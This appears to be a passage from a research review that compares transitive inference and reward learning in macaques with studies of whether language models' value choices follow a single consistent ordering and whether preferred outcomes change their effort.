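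The model predicted below-chance accuracy on untrained interior pairs and a reversed distance effect, but the monkeys scored well above chance and showed the ordinary distance effect. Making the model more sensitive to differences in strength would make it choose the wrong item more often. In such models, differences between items arise from the animal's errors, but the monkeys learned quickly, without the correction trials that pigeons often receive.

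The model did better than expected at joining lists. In Paxton's fourth experiment, the monkeys relearned two seven-item lists, A to G and H to N, and then learned that G beats H. After further practice on all 13 neighbouring pairs, they faced untrained pairs that spanned the two lists:

- They chose correctly on 67% of the pairs that contained no end item from the combined list.
- When the items had held the same position in their original lists, such as B and I, they were 77% correct.
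- When the correct item had held a lower position, as in F against I, they were 59% correct.

Accuracy also rose with distance across the combined list. When Lazareva and colleagues simulated reward strengths, the model predicted the choices between lists quite accurately. Researchers had assumed this was impossible, because B and I should have had similar strengths, and I should have had more than F. To fit the results, the model had to give H a lower strength than G, whose strength was already low because it had never been the rewarded choice before. The items below H then could not form a descending series, so the model failed on pairs within the second list. Joining lists is therefore less decisive evidence against reward models than it seemed, although these particular models still fail.

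Other reward-based learners could avoid being misled by the reversed schedule. A learner that recorded only whether a choice was rewarded, not the size of the reward, could recover the right order by counting wins once all the pairs had appeared. RL-Elo and the model of Ciranka and colleagues also learn from which item was correct, so the number of drops need not affect them.

A learner can even take full account of reward size if it also considers what each item is up against. Suppose it predicts the payoff of a choice by adding one number for the item it chooses and another for the item it rejects. After training on neighbouring pairs under the reversed schedule, it compares B with D as follows:

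- Beside C, choosing B pays two drops and choosing D pays none, so B's own number is two higher than D's.
- Choosing C pays three drops beside D and none beside B, so rejecting D is worth three more than rejecting B.
- Choosing B over D should therefore pay five drops more than choosing D over B.

The learner picks B although every number it stores comes from reward. The reversed schedule therefore refutes the idea that an animal chooses by how much reward each item has given on its own, but not reward-based learning in general. Paxton's results are harder to explain with this learner, because it would also choose B when B gave one pellet and D gave two, and the monkeys usually chose D. Neither a pure ranking nor a simple tally of rewards explains the choices of both sets of monkeys, which favours the view that animals use both rank and reward.

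### Separating reward from rank in a trained agent

Developers can run the same test on an artificial agent trained by reinforcement learning, since they set its reward. They could train copies of an agent on the same neighbouring pairs, rewarding only the higher-ranked option in each pair. The size of the reward would rise with rank for one copy, fall with rank for another and stay equal for a third. Suppose the copies then choose B over D 97%, 60% and 90% of the time, in that order. The agents would have learned the ranking, but reward size would also be affecting their choices.

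Unlike with a monkey, researchers can switch off an agent's learning before the test and then present B with D thousands of times, which removes the uncertainty about first trials in Jensen's experiment. They should also train several copies from different random starting points and report each copy's results separately, since copies may differ as much as Lazareva's pigeons did.

Success would not necessarily show that the agent had stored an order. Many agents take all the available options as input, so they could pass in the same way as the learner that adds two numbers. Agents trained by policy gradient, which makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward it earned, could pass too. Suppose such an agent keeps one score per option, starting from zero, and trains once on each neighbouring pair under the reversed schedule. A gains 1, B loses 1 and gains 2, C loses 2 and gains 3,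 and so on, so A to F each end at 1 and G ends at −6.

At this point the agent has learned only that G is worst. As it becomes confident about F against G, further training on that pair has less effect, and F's losses to E begin to lower F's rank. The agent then learns the rest of the order from the bottom up, ending with A against B. It might therefore seem to have no ranking when tested early in training but have a complete one later.

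An option's frequency can also vary independently of its rank. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a language model to put following instructions above finishing the task, finishing the task above speed, and speed above saving money. The first copy gets equal numbers of examples of each comparison, and the second gets ten times as many examples in which speed beats saving money. If only the second copy chooses speed over following instructions, repeated reward for speed has outweighed its place in the ranking. The extra examples should be mixed in with the others, because a long block of one comparison could also make the model forget the rest.

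A developer might create such imbalances without intending to signal priority, by giving larger rewards for difficult cases or including far more examples of one kind of conflict than another. An agent that responded like Paxton's monkeys would make the intended choice in every conflict it had trained on, but would still favour the option that had earned larger rewards in a new one.

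## Whether a language model's value choices follow one ordering

Outside researchers can't retrain a commercial language model under different reward schedules, so most studies of what models value test whether a single ordering can account for a finished model's choices.

### The case for a single scale

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a language model's value choices can follow one ordering. They tested 23 models on their 500 outcomes. To avoid asking about every pair, they began with a random selection of pairs, fitted a mean and a variance to each outcome, and used the fit to choose further pairs. They favoured pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They usually put each question to a model ten times.

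If a model's choices follow one scale, scores fitted to some of those choices should predict the others. These predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also gave more one-sided answers and produced fewer loops, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. For the largest models, the probability of a loop among three outcomes fell below 1%.

Loops become rarer partly because the answers become more one-sided. Suppose a model picks the higher-ranked option with probability p in every pair. One answer per pair then produces a loop among three options with probability p(1 − p), which is 24% when p is 60%, 5% when it is 95% and 1% when it is 99%. The underlying order is the same in all three cases, so a model with many loops may still have an order that it follows only weakly. The low rate in the largest models is still good evidence of order, because one-sided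 answers that followed no order would form loops a quarter of the time.

Choices simulated from a model's fitted scores are a fairer baseline than coin flips. If a model's choices contain fewer loops than coin flips would produce, that shows only that the choices have some order. Evidence against a single scale would be more loops than the simulated choices contain. Jee and Shaw (2026) used both baselines in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, where they asked eight models to choose between 200 films.

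Models also tend to favour a particular label when they have no strong preference. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it picked whichever option was labelled A. It picked the money in both presentation orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret choosing the same letter in both orders as a sign of indifference. Averaging over the two orders counts these choices as an even split, and the scores then predict held-out choices better.

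Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found the same habit when they offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios with identical returns and risks. Nine of the models put at least 95% of the probability, on average, on one label. When the portfolios differed, and after a correction for position, the models were highly consistent. In sets of three where two choices implied a third, the third agreed at least 95% of the time for 11 models and 86% of the time for the other. However, a portfolio, unlike a moral dilemma, comes with two numbers that describe it completely, so a model can calculate a score for it on the spot.

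A model's choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity if, whenever it chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that researchers usually assume this condition and look for evidence against it, so a study can appear to support it merely by being too small to detect violations. Toyoda's test instead assumes the condition is violated and looks for evidence that it holds. By the test's formula, if a model follows one order 60% of the time on each of three pairs, 100 answers per pair are not quite enough to establish transitivity at the usual 5% level.

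### How consistent orderings can look inconsistent

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that a model may draw on several internally consistent orderings. For example, a model might follow the order A, B, C 60% of the time and B, C, A the other 40%.

| Ordering | Share of occasions | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
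| A, B, C | 60% | always | always | always |
| B, C, A | 40% | never | always | never |
| Overall rate | | 60% | 100% | 60% |

A model that ranks three values in the order A, B, C 60% of the time and B, C, A the other 40% always chooses B over C, but chooses A over B and A over C only 60% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require it to choose A over C every time, even though each ordering is consistent. If the model draws a new ordering for each question, its answers to the three pairs form a loop 24% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. With a third ordering, even the overall rates can form a loop. A model that uses the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B equally often chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

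Chawla and colleagues tested seven models on four tasks, each with 50 items compared in every possible pair. Two tasks called for judgement about which joke was funnier and which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma. The other two had correct answers, and asked for comparisons of the populations of American cities and the half-lives of radioactive isotopes. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both presentation orders, with random letters as labels.

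For each set of three items, the team measured how far the model's choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then averaged the shortfalls. Random variation in the answers produces some shortfall even if the model has one ordering. To estimate how much, the team scored each item by its average win rate and fitted a curve that converts the gap between two scores into a choice probability, requiring only that a wider gap never lower the probability. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve.

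The real shortfall exceeded the simulated one for nearly every model and task. The excess also appeared when the team analysed each wording and presentation order separately, so pooling different prompts can't fully explain it.

The excess ranged from 0.02 to 9 percentage points. These are averages over all sets of three, so an average of 5 points could mean an excess of 5 points in every set or of 50 points in one set in ten. In one of the severe violations, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

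Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, each with its own scores and share of random choices. They held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choice rates on those pairs from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ordering. Its advantage was largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and populations.

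### Other causes of the violations

A single scale can also violate strong stochastic transitivity if some items' positions are much less certain than others'. Chawla and colleagues tested single scales with the same noise for every item, but Mazeika and colleagues fitted a formula that gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose B is at 1 and C at 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, while A is at 14 with a standard deviation of 50. The formula then gives rates of 60% for A over B, nearly 100% for B over C, and 61% for A over C. One ordering can therefore produce almost the same rates as those in the table above.

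The violations therefore don't refute that formula. Chawla and colleagues didn't compare the mixture with it, only with single orderings that have uniform noise. The formula can't produce a loop in the underlying rates, so the loop in GPT-OSS 20B's choices is stronger evidence against it, provided that the loop isn't a result of sampling error.

Uncertainty about particular items could explain one of the clearest examples of multiple orderings. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the mixture placed Denver third by population in two orderings and 41st in the most heavily weighted one. Denver is actually 19th. Populations have only one true order, so the different orderings reflect uncertainty about Denver's population rather than competing values.

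The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture needed only about one ordering, but all nine still had more violations than a single ordering with uniform noise would produce. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the excess was nearly 8 points.

Memory for particular pairs might explain some of these cases. On the learned-ranking account, a network with only one set of scores can still violate strong stochastic transitivity if it has a little pair memory, because that memory can make it prefer B more strongly over C than over D. A language model could show the same pattern if its training text included direct comparisons of some of the items.

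Choice rates alone can't identify the orderings in a mixture, either. A model that follows A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half chooses each item in every pair 50% of the time. So does a model that alternates between B, A, C and C, A, B, and so does one that chooses at random. Researchers could ask several questions in the same conversation to see whether a model keeps to one ordering within a conversation but switches between conversations, although asking them together might also make later answers agree with earlier ones.

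### Seven moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?*, by Katelyn Wasson, Kiwon Song and colleagues, finds less support for mixtures. The items were one-sentence stories, each describing a violation of one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one story a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), and in another a mayor says that a neighbouring town is much better (loyalty). The stories were divided into six blocks, from most to least severe, with one story per principle in each block. Five models judged which of two violations was worse for all 21 pairs in each block, in both presentation orders. This gave 60 choice sets, one for each combination of model, block and order.

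The models answered without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer from the model's scores for its first token, so they didn't need repeated samples. For each choice set, they checked whether the model follows a single ranking on every pair at least half the time (the weak test) or at least 90% of the time (the strict test). The mixture test checks whether some combination of rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities.

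| Model | Passed weak test (of 12) | Passed strict test | Passed mixture test | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 | 39 |

A pass rate of 36 in 60 is far above chance. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of 21 choices are consistent with a ranking, so a model that chose at random would pass the weak test about once in 400 sets.

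A choice set also fails the weak test if it contains even one loop among the 35 possible groups of three from the seven principles. Across all 60 choice sets, only 39 groups of three, or 1.9%, form loops. Fifteen of the 24 failures had just one loop, which reversing a single choice would remove. In 51 of the 60 choice sets, therefore, one ranking agrees with at least 20 of the 21 choices. Counting loops rather than failures brings these results closer to those of Mazeika and colleagues, although they measured loops in sampled answers and these loops are in the more probable answers.

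More seriously, the rankings depended on which story came first. Swapping the two stories changed the ranking or the loops in 26 of 30 cases. In Grok's fourth block, physical care fell from first to sixth and emotional care rose from sixth to first. Grok's choices formed a complete ranking each time, but they can't have followed one stable order of principles.

### What averaging creates and hides

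Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. Four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test. Physical care came first and loyalty last in all four rankings. Gemini was one of the four, although none of its separate choice sets had passed the mixture test. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact.

Averaging can make choices fit a mixture of rankings when they didn't before. Choices that already fit a mixture will still fit one after averaging, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. Averaging can also create or destroy a single ranking. The table shows an example of each, the first from Wasson and colleagues.

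| Choice sets | A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% | Ranking A, B, C |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | Ranking B, C, A |
| Average of the two | 55% | 75% | 45% | Loop |
| Third set | 60% | 60% | 40% | Loop |
| Fourth set | 90% | 90% | 90% | Ranking A, B, C |
| Average of the two | 75% | 75% | 65% | Ranking A, B, C |

The paper concludes that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones. But in its results, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the ranking in both presentations of the model's fourth block, so the average describes some of that model's real choices.

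Whether averaging misleads depends on what researchers average. Mazeika and colleagues average two presentations of the same question, which removes a preference for a position or letter. Wasson and colleagues also average across six different stories for each principle. A model could reasonably rate killing cats as worse than unfair grading, but a bribe as worse than rapping a student's hand with a ruler. Averaging only the two presentations within each block would show how many failures came from position alone.

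Different questions can also produce different rankings. Jee and Shaw got one ranking of films when they asked which film a model preferred and another when they asked which it would recommend to a general audience. Pooling the two sets of answers would give a scale that matches neither question.

### Why the ends of the rankings were steadier

In the 36 choice sets with a ranking, physical care came first or second 28 times, compared with an average of about ten if the rankings were random. Authority and loyalty took the bottom two places 20 times, compared with about two by chance. The middle of the rankings varied more, and sanctity ranked first in some sets and last in others.

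The pattern resembles an end effect but probably has a different cause, since nobody trained these models on neighbouring pairs of moral principles. The end items are steadier partly because they have only one neighbour. In a list of seven items, six neighbouring pairs could swap. Each end item belongs to one of those pairs and every other item to two, so small disturbances move the end items half as often as the others.

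The severity of the stories is another likely cause. In every block, people had rated the loyalty violation the mildest, and the physical-care violation 0.8 to 1.3 points worse on a five-point scale. The models' rankings may reflect the fact that the loyalty stories were less serious. Severity explains the top of the rankings less well, because people rated the fairness violation worst in the first three blocks, but no model ranked it above third in those blocks. Researchers could separate the two causes by pairing severe disloyalty with mild physical harm. If models still rated the physical harm worse, the principle violated would probably matter in itself.

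### Why the two studies disagree about mixtures

The disagreement comes partly from terminology. Chawla and colleagues use "random utility" for a model with one fixed score per item plus uniform noise, which they reject in favour of several orderings. Wasson and colleagues reject a general random utility model, by which they mean any mixture of orderings, including the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted. The two teams also collected and judged the choices differently.

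| | Mazeika and colleagues | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 outcomes | 50 per task | Seven principles, with new stories in each block |
| Pairs | A selection | All | All |
| Answers | Repeated samples | Repeated samples, after reasoning in some models | First-token probabilities, without reasoning |
| Presentation orders | Averaged | Pooled when fitting the mixture | Tested separately |
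| Standard | Predicting the winner in held-out pairs | Predicting held-out rates better than one ordering | Reproducing every probability |

Much of the conflict comes from using different standards. A mixture of orderings can predict choices better than a single ordering does and still fail to reproduce them exactly. Exact reproduction is a strict standard because any ordering can satisfy at most two of the three choices A over B, B over C, and C over A, so the rates of those choices in a mixture can't add up to more than 200%. Suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C 95% of the time each, and A over C 85% of the time. It chooses C over A the other 15% of the time, so the total is 205% and no mixture fits. The same choices easily pass the weak test, because the model chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C more than half the time each.

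The mixture test is even harder to pass with first-token probabilities, because they have no sampling error that could explain a small excess over the test's limit. They also reflect a model's answer before it has reasoned, and reasoning might make its choices more or less orderly.

Presentation may affect both results. Chawla and colleagues found violations within each wording and presentation order, but they fitted the mixture to the pooled answers. Some of the mixture's orderings may therefore be specific to particular prompts, and Grok's fourth block shows how much two such orderings can differ.

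### Accurate predictions despite violations

High accuracy on held-out choices does not rule out any of these violations, because accuracy depends only on which option is chosen more often. A model that chooses A over B and B over C 95% of the time each, but A over C only 55% of the time, falls 40 points short of strong stochastic transitivity. The order A, B, C still predicts the more frequent choice in all three pairs. Mazeika and colleagues measured accuracy this way, reducing each choice rate to the more frequent choice. Chawla and colleagues measured the error in the predicted rates, which would reveal the violation.

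A single ordering can predict a model's choices accurately even when those choices contain loops. Suppose a model follows the order A to G on every pair except that it chooses G over A. The order predicts 20 of its 21 choices, or 95%, but the exception creates five three-item loops, one for each item between A and G. For example, the model chooses A over B, B over G, and G over A.

How often a model favors one value over another matters when a developer wants one priority to prevail almost every time. A model that puts safety above speed 55% of the time and one that does so 99% of the time both rank safety higher, so a test of accuracy would not distinguish them.

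### What consistent choices leave open

Even perfectly transitive choices would not show how a model produces them. The ordering, item-value and learned-ranking accounts all predict such choices, and separately memorised comparisons can look just as consistent. Strong stochastic transitivity is a more informative test for step-by-step linking, which tends to violate it, so a model that satisfied it on many pairs would probably not be linking step by step. A violation would not establish linking, because several orderings, uneven uncertainty and memorised pairs can also cause violations.

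Consistent choices also don't show that the fitted scores affect a model's work or correspond to anything inside the network. A model might evaluate each option from its description when given the choice, as it could with the portfolios, without storing a ranking of outcomes. It could then rank options that nobody had compared before, but rewording an option might change its rank.

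## Whether a learned order carries over to new lists, tasks and actions

A model whose choices fit one ranking might use that ranking only when asked to choose. Similarly, a monkey that has learned to touch the higher-ranked of two pictures may have knowledge of the order that it can use for other purposes, or only a habit tied to the training task.

### Joining two lists

Experimenters can test whether a learned order carries over by training a learner on one new pair that links two lists it already knows. In *Concurrent Conditional Discrimination Tests of Transitive Inference by Macaque Monkeys*, Treichler and Van Tilburg (1996) taught six macaques two five-item lists, A to E and F to J, then trained them on the linking pair, E and F. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten items, 25 span the two lists. The monkeys had practised only one of those 25, but if all ten items form a single series,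 that pair determines the order of the other 24.

In *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, Miconi and Kay (2023) cite the experiment as evidence that monkeys can quickly work out the order of the joined series. They also note that the monkeys did poorly on pairs right beside the link.

Later experiments found limits. Treichler and Van Tilburg (1999), in *Training requirements and retention characteristics of serial list organization by macaque monkeys*, concluded that even experienced monkeys organise items in memory only if they know all the relations between them. Treichler, Raghanti and Van Tilburg (2007), in *Serial list linking by macaque monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, taught four macaques six 15-item lists and tried to join three of them by training two linking pairs. In principle, the order of the other 673 between-list pairs follows from those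 two. The three lists did not merge immediately, although three five-item lists had done so in earlier work.

Success at joining lists doesn't prove that an animal stores an order either, because a reward model reproduced the choices Paxton's monkeys made between joined lists.

### Putting old items into new lists

A derived list is made of items from several old lists. In *Absolute and Relative Knowledge of Ordinal Position*, Kao, Jensen and colleagues taught 35 students five lists of five photographs, using only neighbouring pairs. Each derived list contained one photograph from each old list, in the same position it had held there. Every pair in the test was new, and no chain of trained pairs connected the photographs.

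The students' estimated accuracy on the first trial was 65% for items in neighbouring positions and 75%, 82% and 88% for items two, three and four positions apart. Kao and colleagues call this positional inference, because the students assumed that an item's place in one list would hold in another. The assumption isn't logically valid, since the fastest runner in one school may be slower than the slowest in another.

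In a second experiment, a different group learned the same five lists, but most of the derived lists changed the items' positions. The table shows how well someone relying only on the old positions would do on each new list.

| New order (letters show old positions) | Pairs correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 10 |
| B, C, D, A, E | 7 |
| A, E, C, D, B | 5 |
| D, E, A, C, B | 3 |
| E, D, C, B, A | 0 |

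The more a list changed the items' positions, the more slowly people learned it, as expected if they started from the old positions. Monkeys showed a similar pattern with four-item lists. They learned derived lists almost without error when the items kept their old positions, but derived lists that changed the positions were as hard as entirely new lists.

As with monkeys' choices between unconnected lists, linked pairs can't explain these results, but item scores might. Items can keep their scores in new pairings, although Kao and colleagues argue that the new pairings make earlier associations with reward irrelevant. If training on each list gives its items the scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, a learner that compares scores will choose correctly on every derived list in which items keep their old positions, and will also show a distance effect.

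A language model could do the same with priorities. If a developer trains it on one list of priorities for tutoring and another for purchasing, it might rank the top purchasing priority above the lowest tutoring one, even though nobody had compared the two.

### From choosing pairs to touching a sequence

In 2013, Jensen and colleagues tested whether a learned order transfers between two tasks. One was the usual choice between two pictures, and the other was simultaneous chaining, in which a monkey earns food only after touching all the pictures in the right order.

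Three macaques spent four days, or 160 trials, learning a five-picture sequence. On the fifth day they were shown pairs of pictures from a nine-picture sequence, in which the five familiar pictures alternated with four new ones, and chose one picture from each pair. When both pictures were familiar, accuracy was close to its eventual ceiling from the first trial and was higher for pictures further apart in the sequence, whereas accuracy on pairs of new pictures rose gradually.

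The monkeys were also tested for transfer in the other direction, from pairs to sequences. They had 120 trials of choosing between two pictures from a five-picture list, covering all ten pairs, and 24 hours later had 40 trials of touching the same five pictures in order. They did this with 25 lists. A monkey that guessed, but never touched the same picture twice, would complete a sequence once in 120 attempts on average. Compared with new lists, the monkeys made more correct touches from the start and learned about twice as fast.

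Reward history doesn't easily explain the transfer from sequences to pairs. The monkeys got food only after the last touch in a sequence, so later pictures were closer in time to food, yet the monkeys chose the earlier picture in each pair. But the two tasks require similar actions. Touching the earlier of two pictures is also the correct first step in a sequence of just those two, so a single score for how soon to touch each picture would be enough for both tasks. The monkeys' order was not specific to one task, but the experiment doesn't show that they could use it for a different kind of action.

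### Why ordinary training may not join lists

Joining lists is a harder test for neural networks than choosing B over D, because a network with ordinary training can rank the items within each list and still fail to connect the two lists. The table uses illustrative scores for two four-item lists to compare two ways of learning that D, the lowest item in one list, ranks above E, the highest in the other.

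| Item | Before the link | Only D and E move | Each list moves as a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| D | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| G | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| H | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |

If only D and E move, D ends up above C and E ends up below F, so the learner gets two pairs wrong that it already knew. A learner that also moves C and F part of the way could still end up with C and D too close together, which might explain the monkeys' trouble with pairs next to the link. A network with pair memories can instead store D over E as an exception and leave every score unchanged, but then it learns nothing about B and F.

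Some people seem to do the same. In a brain-imaging experiment that Yang and Maass later modelled, 34 people learned two orders, each of six unfamiliar objects ranked by an invented property called "brispiness". Before learning how the orders were related, people tended to match objects by position, ranking the top object of one order above the second object of the other. They then had just 20 trials comparing the lowest object of the first order with the highest of the second, and learned that the one from the first order ranked higher.

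On average, they then treated the 12 objects as one long series, but people varied widely. The less accurate half had learned the linking pair, choosing correctly on it 86% of the time, up from 6% before the link. But on other pairs they largely behaved as if the two orders were still separate.

A small network trained by gradient descent matched people's choices closely before it was trained on the linking pair. It then learned that pair as an exception, even after prolonged training. The researchers got it to join the orders by adding a record of how certain it was about the relation between any two objects, so that when one object moved, objects with a well-established relation to it moved too. If this record hardly changed, the network still learned an exception, and if it changed too fast, the linked objects broke away from their own lists.

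Yang and Maass found a simpler solution, in which an object's rank is the sum of two numbers, one for the object and one for the list in which it appeared. Changing a list's number shifts the ranks of all its objects by the same amount. This works well as long as the learner can tell which list each object belongs to.

### A network that revives absent items

Miconi and Kay trained a network of 200 units to be good at learning new orders, and it became able to join lists without being designed or trained to do so. The network learned in two ways. Within each episode, it was given a new list of four to nine items and could change some of its own connections in response to feedback. Between episodes, gradient descent adjusted the rest of the network, including how easily each connection could change, so that it would learn the next list better.

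Within an episode, connections changed by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a connection according to the activity at its two ends:

change in connection = m × activity of receiving unit × activity of sending unit.

The network produces the signal m itself, so it controls when it learns and in which direction. Suppose that it has already learned A to D and E to H, and now meets D with E. The trial has four steps:

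1. D and E appear. The input connections treat the two places on the screen as opposites, so the network's activity represents roughly the difference between the items.
2. The changeable connections turn that difference into a position along one direction of activity, which determines the choice. At the same time, the network revives coded versions of D and E, and of the neighbours it has seen beside them, C and F.
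3. Feedback arrives. A small burst of m ties D and E together, so that either can revive the other in future. The network also revives a coded version of the direction it used to choose.
4. A larger burst of m, which depends on whether the choice was right, links all the revived items to that direction. C and D move one way, and E and F move the other.

In runs where C had never appeared with D, C did not move. Items that the network revived more strongly also moved further. Some training runs produced a different kind of network that did not revive absent items. It was only slightly less accurate on single lists, so the usual test would barely have distinguished it from the first kind, but it failed to join two lists.

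The joining test gave the network ten trials on each list and four on the linking pair. As a control, Miconi and Kay replaced the four linking trials with one trial of E against F, which gives no information about how the lists are related. The network then did very well on distant pairs across the lists but worse than chance on close ones, because it compared positions as Kao and colleagues' students did. It made a similar error when random sampling left out the middle pair of a single list. It confidently chose E over D, because E had appeared to be the top of one list and D the bottom of another.

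Betasort's designers programmed it to move items that aren't on the screen, whereas Miconi and Kay's network learned to do this during training. The network also combines the ordering and pair-linking accounts, because it uses its memories of which items appeared together to update their positions on a scale.

Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, built a simpler version in which activity flows only forwards and a separate control network produces m. They trained it on single lists of eight items, then tested it on joining two lists of four. On pairs that took one item from each list and included neither end item of the joined series, it was 92% accurate with one learning signal and 98% with two. Eight other learning systems scored 50% to 84%. The AutoHebb networks could also learn lists of 20 items, much longer than any in their training.

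Levine and colleagues then removed parts to find the simplest network that could do each task. For a single list, one set of changeable connections was enough to give each item a score and update only the scores of the items on the screen. Joining lists required two sets, one to record which items had appeared together and the other to record past responses. When an item appears, this network recalls the item's former partners and infers the item's rank from the outcomes of their trials as well as its own.

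This recall contributes to an item's rank during a choice, so AutoHebb is closer to the pair-linking account than Miconi and Kay's network is. Both models can apply a new fact to items that aren't present, so joining lists can't be used to tell whether a learner had stored the combined order before choosing.

### Offering a model the outcomes it prefers

A similar question about values is whether the outcomes a language model ranks highly affect its behavior when nobody asks it to rank them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, tests whether such outcomes make a model write better.

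Zhou and Ackerman first ranked outcomes for each of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Some outcomes were lives saved among people of a given religion or nationality or animals of a given species, and others were political policies. These rankings predicted held-out choices with about 94% accuracy.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority decided.

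A contributor to the forum discussion *do llms have desires* points out that a model's report of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. Holding the task constant and changing only the outcome avoids this problem.

The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first version named in each row, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
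| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for greater effort against no request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes produced no clear improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Requests for effort produced a clear improvement in 25, so the models could write better and the judges could detect it. These requests led to longer texts with rarer words, and to essays with deeper arguments.

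Zhou and Ackerman also checked several other explanations. A wider gap between the two outcomes in a model's ranking made no difference, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. The models had not already reached their limit, since requests for effort easily beat the ordinary prompt, but preferred outcomes did no better than that prompt. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not produce better writing than a competition with nothing at stake.

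The experiment can't exclude a small effect. The interval for preferred outcomes extends to 3.6 points above chance, while effort requests averaged 26.8 points above it. If a preferred outcome had the full effect of an effort request one time in ten and no effect otherwise, the win rate would be about 52.7%, which is within the interval. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, because of the cost.

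### Whether a hypothetical reward is a fair test

The monkeys in the reward experiments drank the water they earned, whereas the models only read that a sponsor would pay for something and may have treated the promise as part of a writing exercise. The elicitation questions were also hypothetical, but the model only had to name the outcome it preferred. In the competition, its writing could affect the outcome only by beating unknown rivals. If extra care raised the chance of winning by two percentage points, a gap of 10 units between two outcomes would add only 0.2 units of motivation.

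The less preferred outcomes were often good too. A doctor may care more about one patient than another and still treat both as well as possible. Developers also train models to give good answers on any subject, and that habit could outweigh a preference between two worthy causes. The effort requests don't settle the matter, because a model can follow an instruction to write better without being able, or inclined, to write better for the sake of an outcome.

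The harmful outcomes made the writing worse, so the models did not simply ignore the sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to reject, rather than outcomes from each model's own ranking. The decline may therefore reflect a trained reluctance to help with harmful projects. Offering each model the outcomes it ranks lowest, including harmful ones, would show whether its ranking predicts the decline.

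A ranking of outcomes may also be too general to predict effort on a particular piece of writing. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about personality tests, which predict specific behaviours only weakly even in people. Asking people whether they intend to do a specific thing predicts their behaviour considerably better.

Zhou and Ackerman's result is therefore good evidence that a promised outcome doesn't work as an incentive in this setting, but weaker evidence that the ranking affects nothing beyond the questions used to measure it. Jensen's macaques carried an order from one way of selecting pictures to another. Working harder for a higher-ranked picture would be a different use of that order, and nobody tested whether the macaques would do it.

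### Advice, refusals and games

Models' preferences carry over to some other choices. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models at the UK AI Security Institute. They found that each model's preferences among entities were highly consistent across two ways of measuring them. They then looked at the models' donation advice, refusals and task performance, without telling the models to act on their preferences. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, donation advice and refusals followed the preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

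This pattern fits the writing experiment. Recommending where to donate is similar to choosing between two recipients, so a model can use the same ranking for both. But it can do a task well without comparing recipients.

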